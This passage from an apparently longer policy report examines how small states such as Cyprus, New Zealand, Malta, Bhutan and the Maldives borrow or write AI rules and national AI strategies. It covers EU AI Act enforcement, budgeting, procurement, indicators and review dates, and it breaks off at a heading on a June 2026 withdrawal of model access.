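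A country that had copied the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, dates included, would now be enforcing high-risk duties more than a year before the EU, with almost no standards for companies to follow. Its officials would have to judge each system from first principles, which a small regulator is least able to do. A country can avoid this by tying each start date to the EU's, but a foreign legislature would then set part of its timetable.

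The delay also leaves the content of the high-risk rules largely in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers those rules excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the EU may amend the Act again before 2028, and a state that had copied it would have to follow or diverge. The Act's bans on certain practices, however, have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments added new bans. A small state that wants to borrow from the Act can start with the bans, which are short and need no certifying laboratories, and wait to adopt the high-risk rules until the EU has some experience of enforcing them.

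### Staffing a law that a country cannot refuse

Malta, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Estonia must follow the EU AI Act, which applies directly in every EU member, but they choose who enforces it at home. Each member had to name two kinds of authority by August 2025: one to approve the laboratories that certify products, and one to inspect AI systems once they are on the market. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found in June 2026 that only nine of the 27 members had named both.

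Small members did better than large ones. The nine include seven of the EU's twelve members with about six million people or fewer, among them Cyprus, Malta and Slovenia, but only two of the fifteen larger members. Short lines of command probably helped, although naming an authority is much easier than staffing it. Estonia, which ranks first in the Oxford Insights ranking for the use of AI in government, had named neither.

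The small EU members have chosen different designs. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Malta's data protection commissioner, the IDPC, supervises high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes, while the Malta Digital Innovation Authority supervises the rest. Ireland used fifteen existing bodies and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Officials in Latvia, a country of under two million, proposed using twelve to fourteen bodies. A single body can pool its few specialists, but they have to learn about sectors such as banking and health care. Fourteen bodies would each know their own sector, but giving each one two AI specialists, so that one can cover for the other, would take 28 people. For Latvia, the Cypriot design looks safer, with sector regulators available to advise when needed.

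The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). This spares member states such as Malta the hardest task, because they don't need anyone who can examine a frontier model. The Commission expects to recruit about 40 contract staff in 2027 to strengthen enforcement by its AI Office, if the budget allows (European Commission, 2026), but even it finds such people scarce. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, policy researcher Siddhi Pal describes the pool of European AI specialists as very small and notes that many leave for higher American salaries. A country outside the EU that copied the Act's chapter on general-purpose models would have to find its own examiners.

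Iceland and Liechtenstein are in between. They belong to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to three non-members, and they normally adopt the EU's market rules. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Act did not yet apply to them, and their officials attended meetings of its coordinating board only as observers.

### How earlier borrowed laws have worked

It is too early to know how copies of the AI Act will perform, but governments have been importing laws for centuries. The best-known statistical study of how imported laws perform is *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard. It compares 49 countries, separating those that developed their legal systems internally from those that received them from abroad. Among the receivers, it separates countries that had adapted the law to local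 conditions, or whose people already knew its basic principles, from the rest. It measures how well legal institutions worked by combining five indicators, covering the courts, the rule of law, corruption, expropriation and the risk that the government would break contracts.

How a country received its law mattered more to the effectiveness of its institutions than whether the law was English, French, German or Scandinavian in origin. Countries that had adapted the foreign law, or already knew it, had more effective institutions than those that had done neither. More effective institutions went with higher national income, so how a country borrowed its law indirectly affected its prosperity. The effect of the law's origin varied with the measure of institutional quality.

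These results apply only loosely to AI. Most of the transplants were whole legal systems, many imposed by colonial powers, and the countries that received them differed from others in many ways besides their law. An AI statute is a single law added to a legal system that already works to some extent. Still, the finding about familiarity is useful, because a government can check how well its lawyers know the kind of law it is considering. Lawyers in Barbados trained in the common law and have never worked with EU product certification, so they would probably find a British, Australian or Singaporean model easier to apply than the AI Act. Lawyers in Montenegro have spent years adopting EU law and would find the Act more familiar.

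*Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, describes two things that can go wrong inside the receiving government. The first is "isomorphic mimicry", a term from biology for a harmless animal's resemblance to a dangerous one. Governments practise it when they adopt the visible form of a successful institution, such as a modern statute or an agency with the right name, without its ability to do the job. Donors and investors reward the form because it is easy to see. The second is "premature load bearing", in which a new agency receives so many duties that it collapses before it has learned to perform any of them.

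Countries that adopt the same rule can get very different results from it. Alberto Chong and colleagues posted ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries. All the countries had signed a postal convention that required them to return such letters. About 60 per cent came back, after more than six months on average, and the rate ranged from 100 per cent in some countries to zero in others. A rule on auditing algorithms copied from one country to another is unlikely to produce more consistent results.

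Before joining the EU in 2004, Estonia adopted European law in bulk, often before its officials had experience applying it, and they developed that capability later. But the EU paid for some of the training, inspected progress and offered membership as a reward. A Pacific state that copied the AI Act would get no such help. Adopting foreign law seems to work when the jurisdiction it came from stays involved or the adopting state adapts it, and a small state can usually arrange only the adaptation itself.

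### Whether to borrow or to write

The simplest argument for borrowing a foreign framework is that it saves work, though it saves less than it seems to because the country must still enforce the law. If a law takes three lawyers two years to draft and eight officials ten years to enforce, copying the text saves at most six of the 86 person-years. That saving may still be decisive for a ministry with only three lawyers, who are also needed for work on tax and fisheries.

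Copying the EU's AI Act would not by itself give a country's exporters easier access to the European market. A firm that sells recruitment software in Germany has to meet the Act anyway, and if it has no AI law to follow at home, it can already work to one set of rules. A matching law would put the same burden on firms that never export. Matching the EU's privacy rules can bring a benefit, because the Commission can declare a country's data protection "adequate" and let personal data flow there freely, as it did for New Zealand in 2012 under the directive that preceded the GDPR. The AI Act has no equivalent decision for countries that adopt similar rules, so a government that wants easier access for its products has to negotiate an agreement on certification.

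The best argument for borrowing a foreign framework is that it strengthens a small state's bargaining position. A foreign supplier can credibly threaten to leave a small market over an unusual rule, but it can't easily do so over a rule it already meets for 450 million Europeans. Without the threat of EU fines, which reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, suppliers are likely to ignore duties in Fijian law that require separate work in each country. But once a supplier has written a technical file for the EU, sending Fiji a copy takes almost no extra work, and Fiji can make the file a condition of buying.

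A country may need its own rules because foreign law leaves out issues that matter there. The EU, for example, had no reason to legislate on who controls data about Māori. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects objections to the Brussels effect in developing countries, where EU rules may not fit because social norms, economic conditions and enforcement capacity differ from Europe's. Critics reply that every local rule adds to the cost of serving a small market. A government can avoid most of that cost by applying local rules to its own agencies and to local companies. For example, a rule that New Zealand's welfare ministry must have a named official answer for each decision does not require a Californian developer to redesign its model.

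Enforceability is another reason for a state to write its own framework. A ministry with two inspectors can base its rules on what they could check in a week, whereas foreign drafters assumed a foreign inspectorate. However, the ministry may then regulate what is easy to check and neglect what is harmful. It can reduce this risk by first listing the likely harms and then asking which of them its inspectors can check for.

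Supporters of national rules also hope to gain influence in international negotiations, but this argument is weaker. An AI statute from a country as small as Tuvalu is unlikely to sway large powers. Singapore did influence its region, and ASEAN's guide draws heavily on its governance framework, but that framework was voluntary guidance backed by years of technical work. Singapore's influence came from its expertise, which a country can build in a narrow field without passing a general law.

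On balance, small states do best to borrow the rules that bind foreign developers, because they can't enforce such rules alone, and to write their own rules for how their institutions use AI. Existing law can cover much of the rest.

### New Zealand's choice

New Zealand, with about 5.3 million people, chose to regulate AI through existing law. It published its first national AI strategy in July 2025. In the Cabinet paper behind the strategy, *Going for Growth* (2025), from the business ministry, MBIE, then science and technology minister Shane Reti proposed a "light touch, principle-based approach" built on the OECD's AI Principles. The government would apply its privacy, consumer and human-rights laws to AI, amend them where evidence showed a problem, and prefer guidance to standalone AI laws. Agencies would do the work with existing funding.

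Reti's reasons were partly economic. He cited a forecast by Accenture and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, that generative AI could add up to $75 billion to New Zealand's economy by 2038. New Zealand was also the only OECD country without an AI strategy, and it ranked 40th of 188 countries in one index and 35th of 36 in another. Reti acknowledged that having a strategy is a criterion in many indices, and that taking a public position mattered "for the purposes of overseas rankings" and for attracting foreign capital. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock warn about this incentive to adopt policies for the sake of appearances. It did little damage in New Zealand because the strategy relied on existing regulators and created no agency that might fail.

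Under one commitment, New Zealand's rules were to be "no more restrictive" than those of comparable OECD countries. This uses foreign rules to set a maximum but sets no minimum. It also doesn't specify which countries are comparable, so a minister could defend almost any rule, or having none, by choosing the comparison. Denmark, Finland and Ireland are OECD members of similar size and must apply the AI Act, while Switzerland, also a member, has decided against anything so extensive.

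The sharpest criticism appears in the Cabinet paper itself, at the Privacy Commissioner's request. The commissioner agreed that New Zealand did not need a specific AI law yet, but had seen no analysis of where existing rules worked and where they fell short. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, four in five New Zealanders did not consider current regulation of AI adequate. The commissioner suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step. A review of existing law would have cost far less than a new regulator, and the government should have done one before settling on an approach that depends on that law.

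Labour, the main opposition party, offered an alternative on 9 September 2026. According to the law firm MinterEllison's summary, *Labour unveils AI Action Plan* (2026), Labour would create an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, using existing resources, and an online safety regulator in the interior ministry. It would also develop a way for creators to control how AI uses their work and be paid for that use, set rules for data centres, and look for gaps in current law. Labour published no cost for the plan.

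The New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) argued that it was time the country "set its own rules". Yet as MinterEllison points out, the plan draws heavily on a framework that Australia's government announced in July. Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, defended the resemblance as useful to businesses that work in both countries. Borrowing from Australia conflicts less with setting national rules than it seems to. Australia is close, has a similar legal tradition and already shares product rules with New Zealand, so it is the kind of source that Berkowitz and colleagues' findings favour. The plan also kept some matters local, such as work with Māori tribes on their data. Its weak point is staffing, since an office that must coordinate policy, set standards and watch for new risks can't draw on existing resources without taking people from other work.

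The governing National Party kept to its strategy during the 2026 election campaign. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, wanted New Zealand to be "fast followers of good practice", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), and the party opposed a separate AI office or safety agency. David Seymour, who leads National's coalition partner ACT, thought somebody in government should be monitoring developments overseas. A country can't follow good practice quickly unless someone has the job of noticing it, so National's policy requires this kind of monitoring.

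The final count of the 7 November election gave the governing coalition 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority (News Wire, *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin*, 2026). Christopher Luxon, the caretaker prime minister, opened talks with the small Opportunity Party, and the parties were still negotiating on 1 December. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government unlikely before the new year. None of the Opportunity Party's five non-negotiable demands concerns AI. The 2025 strategy therefore remains in place and will probably continue with few changes if the coalition survives.

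### A test for each rule

A ministry doesn't have to settle the whole dispute before it acts. It can put five questions to each rule that someone proposes:

1. What harm would the rule prevent here, and does an existing law already cover it? If one does, the ministry should publish guidance on that law and stop.
2. Whose behaviour has to change? If it is a foreign developer's, borrow a rule that the developer already follows, or accept its certificate. If it is a local agency's or company's, write the rule at home.
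3. Who will handle the first complaint, and what will that person be able to check? If there is no name to put down, narrow the rule or share the work with neighbours.
4. Has the country that wrote the rule begun to enforce it? If not, wait, or set a start date that follows that country's own.
5. What happens when the original changes? The rule should name an official who will decide whether to follow.

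Suppose Fiji is considering whether to adopt the EU's high-risk duties for software that ranks job applicants. Its employment law may already forbid discrimination, but rejected applicants may never learn that software ranked them. Fiji can write its own one-paragraph rule requiring local employers to tell them, and a labour inspector can check compliance by asking to see the notice. The EU won't enforce the developer's duties until December 2027, and Fiji has nobody to audit the software. For now, the government can ask for the developer's European documents when it buys such software for its own recruitment, and reconsider the remaining duties in 2028.

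## Writing a strategy that a small government can carry out

Cyprus, which has about a million people, took almost two years to prepare its current AI strategy. According to OEB's *Public Consultation*, a notice from the national employers' federation, the cabinet set up an eleven-person taskforce from government, business and universities in January 2025, chaired by the government's chief scientist. The taskforce's draft, the National AI Strategy 2032, went out for public comment in summer 2026, and the cabinet approved a revised version on 10 November.

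Most of Cyprus's AI rules come from the EU, so the taskforce could concentrate on what the government should do with the technology. The plan is a useful example because Cypriots then argued in the press about whether the government could carry it out. Any government writing a strategy has to pick a few problems, give each one an owner and a budget, decide the order of the work, set purchasing rules, and decide how and when to check the results.

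### The AI Playbook for Small States

IMDA's playbook, which Singapore and Rwanda compiled from the experience of other small states, is the main guide for such governments. IMDA suggests using AI first in industries the country already has and in services that citizens use directly, such as health care and transport. It also suggests that officials run small pilots and learn from them before extending a service. Training would match each official's job, with data analysts studying machine learning and press officers practising using AI to sharpen government messages. Small companies could try AI tools in a sandbox, a protected trial environment, with help from larger technology firms.

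IMDA suggests starting with existing laws and adding guidelines. New Zealand's privacy commissioner did this in 2023 by explaining how the thirteen principles of the Privacy Act apply to building and using an AI model.

All this is sensible, but a ministry could agree with it and still not know what to do next. The chapters on skills, adoption and trust contain no costs or contract terms, and offer little help in choosing between good projects or deciding who should be responsible for them.

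Those chapters also describe no failures, probably because governments supplied the examples themselves. IMDA reports that AI in farming raised crop yields and cut water use in Mauritius, but gives no figures. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, and IMDA describes chatbots there that guide call-centre nurses through questions to identify urgent cases. Babyl, a digital health service with more than two million registered users in Rwanda, closed a year before the playbook came out, when its British parent company collapsed. An account of how the health ministry coped would have been more useful to other small states than another success story.

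### Picking a few problems

The Cypriot draft had eight priority sectors, six research areas and sixteen flagship projects. The projects included a knowledge assistant for civil servants, fraud detection in public purchasing, forecasts of tourist demand and AI support for shipping, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sets out ambitious roadmap for artificial intelligence*. Each project is reasonable, but if each needs its own manager, engineer and somebody who understands the data, all sixteen would need 48 people.

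A list like this usually grows because every ministry wants an item on it and nobody has the authority to refuse. A reader can check for this by asking which proposals the drafters rejected. If they rejected none, the document only lists what the country might do with AI.

The most detailed critique of the draft, an August 2026 commentary in the Cyprus Mail, argued that eight sectors were too many for a small state. It proposed starting with three areas: public administration, regulated services such as finance and law, and data applications in shipping, tourism or health.

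The government did shorten the list. It still had sixteen flagship programmes when Nicodemos Damianou, the deputy minister for digital policy, presented it in mid-October, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στρατηγική για ΤΝ με 16 εμβληματικά προγράμματα έως το 2032* (2026). Ζάκος (2026), in *Αυτή είναι η νέα Εθνική Στρατηγική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, counted twelve in the version that the cabinet approved four weeks later. The approved version has five priority sectors: finance, health, tourism, legal services and shipping. The cut from the commentator's eight sectors is smaller than it seems, because government is now a separate and higher priority. Only education and entrepreneurship were dropped, and schools have a large programme of their own.

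A small government needs a way to rank proposals. Bhutan's state holding company, DHI, uses a matrix that favours "low effort, high impact" projects, according to Asia News Network's *Private sector shares their role in Bhutan’s AI future at development workshop*. This is a good rule for the first year, though it can leave the hardest problems untouched indefinitely. It also works only if officials describe each proposal as a problem that somebody has now, such as "Applicants wait twenty days for a building permit, mostly because clerks retype the forms", because a proposal like "AI in public administration" is too vague to rank. Describing the permit problem this way may also show that a better form would solve it without AI.

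In the first half of 2024, Finland's transport ministry ran a suitably narrow pilot to test whether generative AI could make drafting legislation more efficient, using one EU law and related legislation as test material. There is some evidence from South Asia that narrow efforts get further. *South Asia’s smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (Shareef, 2026) reports that Sri Lanka launched an AI policy for higher education in 2026 and that Nepal's Supreme Court endorsed rules that let courts use AI but require judges to write the judgments. Bangladesh, which is attempting a general policy, published a second draft in February and was still drafting in November. These few cases can't prove the point, and narrow rules are easier to finish whether or not they do any good.

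### Naming one owner

The Cypriot draft gave roles to a new National AI Authority, an interministerial council, the existing taskforce, specialised committees, the deputy ministry, the chief scientist, AI officers in ministries, an innovation hub, centres of excellence, sectoral steering bodies and the regulators. Both the Authority and the taskforce would have monitored progress. The draft made the deputy ministry responsible for implementation but named the chief scientist the "accountable custodian".

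With this many bodies involved, a project can run late for a long time before anyone has to explain why, because the deputy ministry can blame a committee that hasn't reported, and the committee can blame a ministry that hasn't supplied its data. An early sign of this problem is two organisations sending the cabinet separate progress reports on the same work.

Pakistan, though far larger, shows how a plan can stall before work begins. Its cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025, but the government was still revising the make-up of the council meant to guide it, and the ministry did not ask for nominations until February 2026. Shareef found no public record of the council's members or meetings by the end of the year.

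The commentator wanted one accountable owner for each major initiative, with advisory committees kept out of operations. The owner should be a post with a named deputy. The owner also needs both control of the initiative's budget and the power to stop it, or they will have to answer for failures they could not prevent.

Another difficulty was that the proposed Authority might promote AI, run shared systems and also judge whether those systems complied with the rules. The commentator suggested that the data protection commissioner, the ombudsman and the auditor general provide independent scrutiny. Cyprus already has all three, so this would cost less than a new inspectorate, although each office would need somebody who understands the technology. The approved strategy sets out responsibilities more clearly and strengthens safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus approves its AI strategy.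 Now it must fund it* (2026).

### Attaching money

The commentator considered the lack of a consolidated budget the draft's most important weakness. The taskforce had proposed computing infrastructure, research and investment funds, training schemes, new public bodies and shared government platforms, without giving a total cost for any year. The draft's only general principle on public-sector finance was that allocations would follow performance goals agreed between the finance ministry and the deputy ministry. The government would produce a funding plan by 2028 for the national computing infrastructure, one of the most expensive items.

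The cabinet approved the strategy without settling this. The major costs will appear in a later Action Plan.

Cyprus could have given a range of costs, though there are fair reasons to wait for exact figures. Much of the money will probably come from the EU, whose next long-term budget begins in 2028, and nobody can price a project properly before specifying it. Portugal's government approved its AI agenda and action plan together with a budget of more than €400 million for 2026 to 2030, mostly from European funds, according to Portugal Global (2026). That is about €37 per resident. At the same rate, Cyprus would have about €37 million, or about €3 million for each of the twelve flagship programmes if it spent nothing on schools, training or anything else. The one earlier figure for Cyprus is much smaller, a planned investment of €5 million in AI for the public sector, which Cyprus Mail (2025)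 reported in March 2025.

Even a rough total budget changes the debate over a strategy, because ministries have to compete for the money. If the total is €37 million, the cabinet has to choose between the tourism ministry's proposal and the health ministry's, when without a total it could approve both.

Running costs are easier to overlook than the cost of building a system. Suppose a European grant covers the €1 million cost of building an assistant for citizens, which then costs €300,000 a year to run. Over six years, the ministry has to find €1.8 million itself to run it. The problem usually appears in the third or fourth year, when the grant has ended and the supplier sends a renewal invoice. The commentator therefore asked for annual figures up to 2032 that separated EU money, national money and operating costs.

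### Putting the work in order

The draft's main timetable had periods of 0 to 8 months, 6 to 12 months, 12 to 24 months, and 2026 to 2032. These overlap, and the last one covers the whole period. The taskforce gave no annual milestones for most of the work.

Some tasks have to come before others. A citizens' assistant can give reliable answers about benefits only if the current rules are in one place and in a form that software can read. The Cypriot taskforce found that public bodies held fragmented data under inconsistent standards, and treated a national data policy as a precondition for AI. It proposed a federated system, in which each agency keeps its own records but uses common formats and secure connections so that other agencies can use them. The commentator considered this section of the taskforce's document one of its best.

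Governments are tempted to launch the assistant before the metadata standard because an assistant is easier for ministers to show the public. The taskforce warned of "AI theatre", meaning pilots that bring publicity but no measurable benefit. Observers can detect it by counting how many systems move from trial to ordinary use each year. If the number of pilots keeps rising and the number in use doesn't, the government is probably starting with whatever is easiest to show.

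Cyprus has set firm dates for one sequence of tasks. Work on the government's cloud platform was due to begin in September 2026, with the first architecture complete in December and three government applications running on it by March 2027. The government was still procuring the platform in the summer, so these dates will be an early test of whether it can keep to its schedule. The approved strategy also extended a key deadline, which is reasonable if the original date was unrealistic and the dependent tasks move with it.

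### Setting purchasing rules

A small government buys most of its AI, so a purchasing rule affects more of what it does than a set of principles would. The Cypriot taskforce proposed that ministries share components, such as software that reads documents, directs cases to the right office or answers questions in several languages. Sharing saves a small state from paying for five similar chatbots, each with its own security arrangements. However, one failure can then stop the same service in every ministry, so each shared component needs a manual fallback.

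The draft also set out a life cycle for each project, in which officials would define the problem and check that the data was ready before testing a system, then monitor it after launch and withdraw it if necessary. Contracts have to provide for these steps. Many technology purchases go wrong because the buyer has seen only a demonstration on the supplier's own examples. A ministry should pay for a trial on its own past cases, with personal details removed, and compare the system's answers with what its staff decided. The contract should also state the full price for several years, require notice before the supplier changes the underlying model, and let the ministry leave with its data in a usable form.

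None of these terms requires a new institution. A purchasing office can put them in a standard schedule and refuse to approve contracts that omit it. If clerks are still keeping a parallel spreadsheet six months after a launch, the system isn't doing what it was bought to do, and the official in charge should know this before renewing the contract.

The commentator wanted Cyprus to have purchasing rules and a public register of government AI systems within the first 24 months. The register would list each system's purpose, supplier, contract value, risks and incidents. Keeping it accurate takes staff time, but a small government has few systems to list. Other small states could also use it to see what a supplier charges elsewhere.

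Government purchasing can also help local companies. The commentator thought the government's role as an early customer was the strongest part of the draft's plans for start-ups, because Cyprus already has plenty of grants and support schemes. A company that has sold a working system to its own government can show that system to foreign buyers. But officials in a small country are likely to know the bidders, so competitive tenders matter more there.

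### Choosing indicators

The approved strategy aims to raise the share of Cypriot companies using AI from 9.3 per cent in 2025 to 75 per cent in 2032, an increase of more than nine percentage points a year. The earlier draft had a 50 per cent target for government and priority sectors as well as a 75 per cent target, and did not make clear how the two related. A single figure is an improvement, but its meaning depends heavily on what counts as use. The EU's statistics cover only firms with at least ten employees, which leaves out most Cypriot businesses. They also count a firm with one minor AI tool the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around AI, so a government could approach 75 per cent by giving companies subscriptions to AI tools.

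The strategy also aims for at least 3,000 AI specialists, or about one for every 330 residents. That is a higher proportion than Singapore's target of 15,000 for a population of six million. The draft's definition of a specialist, which included no-code developers and prompt engineers as well as data scientists, helps explain the high target. The commentator wanted separate counts for each occupation and a measure of how many people stay in Cyprus after training.

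The government describes a scenario in which AI raises national productivity by up to 15 per cent and GDP by up to 12 per cent by 2032. A 12 per cent rise in GDP would require nearly 2 per cent of additional growth every year for six years. If both figures use the same baseline, the total amount of work would fall by 2 to 3 per cent, which fits poorly with the promise that AI will support workers rather than replace them. The baselines may differ, but the commentator found no published model that would show whether they do.

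A target to cut citizens' waiting times by 40 per cent is better because people care about waiting times and officials can measure them. It needs a baseline, because if nobody records how long people waited before the new system arrived, any later figure will look like progress. Officials should also check for errors, since an office can reduce waiting by rejecting applications faster.

Damianou intends to measure whether pupils gain skills and learn more, as well as how often they use AI, according to Sigmalive's *«Πράσινο φως» από το Υπουργικό για τη νέα Εθνική Στρατηγική* (2026). The same principle would improve the company target. The draft's goal of three "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, is a poor measure of results. Valuations depend on foreign investors' moods, and a government could meet the goal by persuading three such companies to move their legal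 headquarters to Nicosia.

### Fixing a review date

Estonia's AI strategies cover short periods. The first covered 2019 to 2021, the second covered 2022 and 2023, and the third ends this December. When one expires, officials have to decide what to keep. Cyprus's strategy runs until 2032, and its flagship projects could become obsolete well before then.

A long strategy can work if it has fixed reviews by somebody outside the responsible ministry. The commentator proposed an annual independent review with the option of ending a programme, and a public dashboard showing whether each project was in procurement, on trial, in use or abandoned. The British government publishes a similar tracker for the 50 actions in its AI plan and reported in January 2026 that it had met 38 of them. The count gives easy and hard commitments equal weight, but people can at least use the tracker to see which 12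 remain.

The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), an unsigned draft, uses a simpler format, a table that lists a deadline, a responsible body and an indicator for every action. A ministry with two policy officers could produce such a table in a week. It should add a cost column, which the Ukrainian table lacks.

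### The case for the Cypriot design

Andreou and Tziouvas, academics at the Cyprus University of Technology, defended the taskforce's draft in their contribution to the consultation, judging its overall design economically sound. They liked its focus on industries in which Cyprus already has experience and its idea of sovereignty through partnership, under which the country keeps enough knowledge and control to act freely while relying on others for scale. They argued that the gains from AI are uncertain in size and timing, so the government should set a direction, gather evidence and adjust its spending as it learns. They regarded the GDP and productivity figures as scenarios or targets, not forecasts.

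Andreou and Tziouvas did not reply to the commentator's points one by one, but they also asked for clear responsibilities, a prioritised multi-year budget, a purchasing framework and rigorous evaluation, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The Cyprus Computer Society, a professional body, also welcomed the draft but sent 33 recommendations and pressed for practical results, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus AI strategy needs measurable results, CCS says* (2026).

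The academics and the commentator disagree about whether money and deadlines belong in the strategy or can follow it. The academics treat them as the next stage of a sound plan, while the commentator considers the strategy a blueprint until they exist. For a small state, the commentator has the better case. A large government that approves too many projects can run some of them badly and still have staff for the rest, but in Cyprus every weak project takes specialists from a strong one. A budget would have forced the government to choose between projects in November. The academics are right that uncertainty about the benefits is no reason to do nothing. The Action Plan could still fix most of this if it drops any of the twelve programmes that can't be given both a cost and an owner, and states both for the rest.

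### What Singapore, Estonia and Rwanda have to show

Singapore's second national strategy, published in December 2023, contained fifteen actions. The government followed it in 2024 by committing more than S$1 billion over five years, or about S$33 per resident a year. It has since set aside S$150 million to give companies computing power, tools, training and engineering help, and has made a National AI Council under the prime minister responsible for overall direction. Any small state could follow its strategy with a funded budget line, even if few could match Singapore's spending.

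Results are harder to measure. IMDA reported in 2024 that Singapore's main technology training scheme had placed and trained nearly 18,000 people and that 243,000 had improved their skills. The scheme dates from 2016 and also covers cybersecurity and 5G, so most of this training would have happened without the 2023 strategy. The figures also don't show whether trainees now do anything differently.

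Estonia planned to spend much less on its first strategy (at least €10 million, or about €2.50 per resident a year) and aimed for fifty uses of AI in government. It now runs Bürokratt, an assistant for public services, across several institutions, and is building common governance arrangements for AI in the public sector. Officials could spend so little because earlier governments had already paid for compatible registers and digital identity, and a country without these should not expect the same results for €10 million. Estonia's achievements are also usually reported as numbers of projects, which don't measure hours saved or mistakes avoided. Its 2030 goal of using AI across the entire public sector doesn't measure these either.

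Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023, and the government estimated the cost at $76.5 million over five years, roughly $5.50 per person. The policy's first priority is skills, which Rwanda had been working on since 2011, when it brought in the American university Carnegie Mellon, which now teaches master's courses in AI and engineering in Kigali. A separate programme is committed to teaching digital skills to more than five million people, but IMDA does not say how many have finished. In health care, IMDA reports that chatbots make nurses more productive and shorten response times, but it gives no figures for this either. Rwanda has institutions and at least one service in place to support its policy, but there is very little public data on how either performs.

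### Bhutan and the Maldives in 2026

Bhutan has completed its first strategy, GovTech Bhutan's *National AI Strategy 2025* (2025), and is developing a national AI platform connected to a shared store of government data. DHI InnoTech, the technology arm of the state holding company, describes the plan on its page *Bhutan LLM*. The prototype runs on leading foreign AI models. The platform will stay on foreign cloud services unless there is funding to move it to hardware inside Bhutan.

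Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, remarks that even Bhutan's pursuit of sovereign AI begins with dependence. Starting this way is still sensible for a poor country, because Bhutan can find out whether officials use the platform before it buys expensive machines, and the plan has a fallback it can afford. But the prototype could become permanent by default, so the government should decide in advance which data must never go to a foreign service. For now, Bhutan has only a prototype and a plan, and the prime minister is inviting investors by offering clean energy and a new city, Gelephu, for foreign data centres.

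The Maldives involved the public in setting its AI priorities. In May 2026 five government institutions proposed 23 uses of AI, and citizens ranked them online. The vote was open for seven days in Dhivehi and English, and the organisers verified each vote by text message, according to MBR (2026), a Maldivian news site. The public vote counted for 30 per cent of the score, and an expert jury and a live audience provided the rest. The ranking determined which projects would come first but could not eliminate any.

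The online vote was cheap, and few governments have asked citizens anything so specific about AI. But people who vote online are probably younger and better connected than those who most need help from a public office, and ministries had already chosen the options. A public ranking also gives people a list they can use to check progress, but by December Shareef could find neither the final results nor any account of which systems had gone into service.

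In the same week as the vote, the Maldives opened a national AI centre with a target of 25 uses across government by 2028 (Shakir, 2026). The president had announced an AI bill in April, but it had not appeared on parliament's public list by early December.

### Whether a strategy changes outcomes

Cyprus's cabinet approved an earlier AI strategy in January 2020, with priorities that included skills, business competitiveness, better public services and national data areas, according to the European Commission's *Cyprus AI Strategy Report*. Six years later the taskforce found that digital skills were low, public data was fragmented, and the share of companies using AI was less than half the EU average of about 20 per cent. The government had already begun looking for a "more applied and effective approach", according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan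 on Artificial Intelligence*.

Some things did improve in those years. In its 2025 country report on Cyprus, the European Commission recorded significant progress in companies' use of AI in 2024, though it still rated the level as poor. In 2025 the government portal gained an AI assistant, which the OECD lists as the public sector's first generative AI application. But it is hard to give the 2020 document much credit, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and companies everywhere were taking up AI by the time of these changes.

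Denmark launched its strategy in 2019, within a year of Cyprus. By 2025, about 42 per cent of Danish companies used AI, compared with 9.3 per cent in Cyprus. But Denmark started with larger firms, better digital skills and more compatible public data, and those differences probably mattered more than the strategies did.

No comparative study seems to have isolated the effect of having a strategy. Because governments published their strategies in different years, a researcher could compare the change in AI use after a country published with the change over the same period in countries that had not yet published. But governments that are already keen on AI tend to publish early, so their countries might have pulled ahead anyway. Almost every rich country now has a strategy, which leaves few for comparison. The strategies also differ so much that an average effect would combine funded programmes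 with wish lists. There are too few small states to analyse on their own.

Research on AI itself doesn't test whether a national strategy leads to more AI in the economy, though supporters of strategies often cite it. Andreou and Tziouvas, for example, draw on work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who found that workers became more productive after their employer introduced generative AI. They also draw on a study by Tania Babina and colleagues, in which firms that invested in AI later grew faster. Both findings give a government reason to want more AI in the economy.

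A third study they cite, by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, is about something a government can more easily influence, which is whether AI professors stay at their universities. When professors left, fewer of the affected students founded AI companies. A small country may have only a handful of such professors, so keeping two of them could do more for its start-ups than a new innovation hub.

Andreou and Tziouvas also warn against judging a strategy too early. Earlier general-purpose technologies often showed their full economic effects only after firms had reorganised their work and retrained their staff. A government that finds no effect on national productivity after two years has therefore learned little about whether its strategy is working.

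A small government can learn a lot by testing individual AI services. If Cyprus introduces an AI assistant for permit applications, it can start in half of its district offices, chosen at random, and compare their waiting times and errors with those of the other half over six months. The trial costs little beyond the record-keeping, and a small country can extend the service to everyone soon afterwards if it works.

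## Securing access to AI models and computing power

A permit office that relies on an AI assistant needs access to the underlying model every working day. In most small states a foreign company supplies that model, and in June 2026 the United States government showed that it could cut off such access within hours.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

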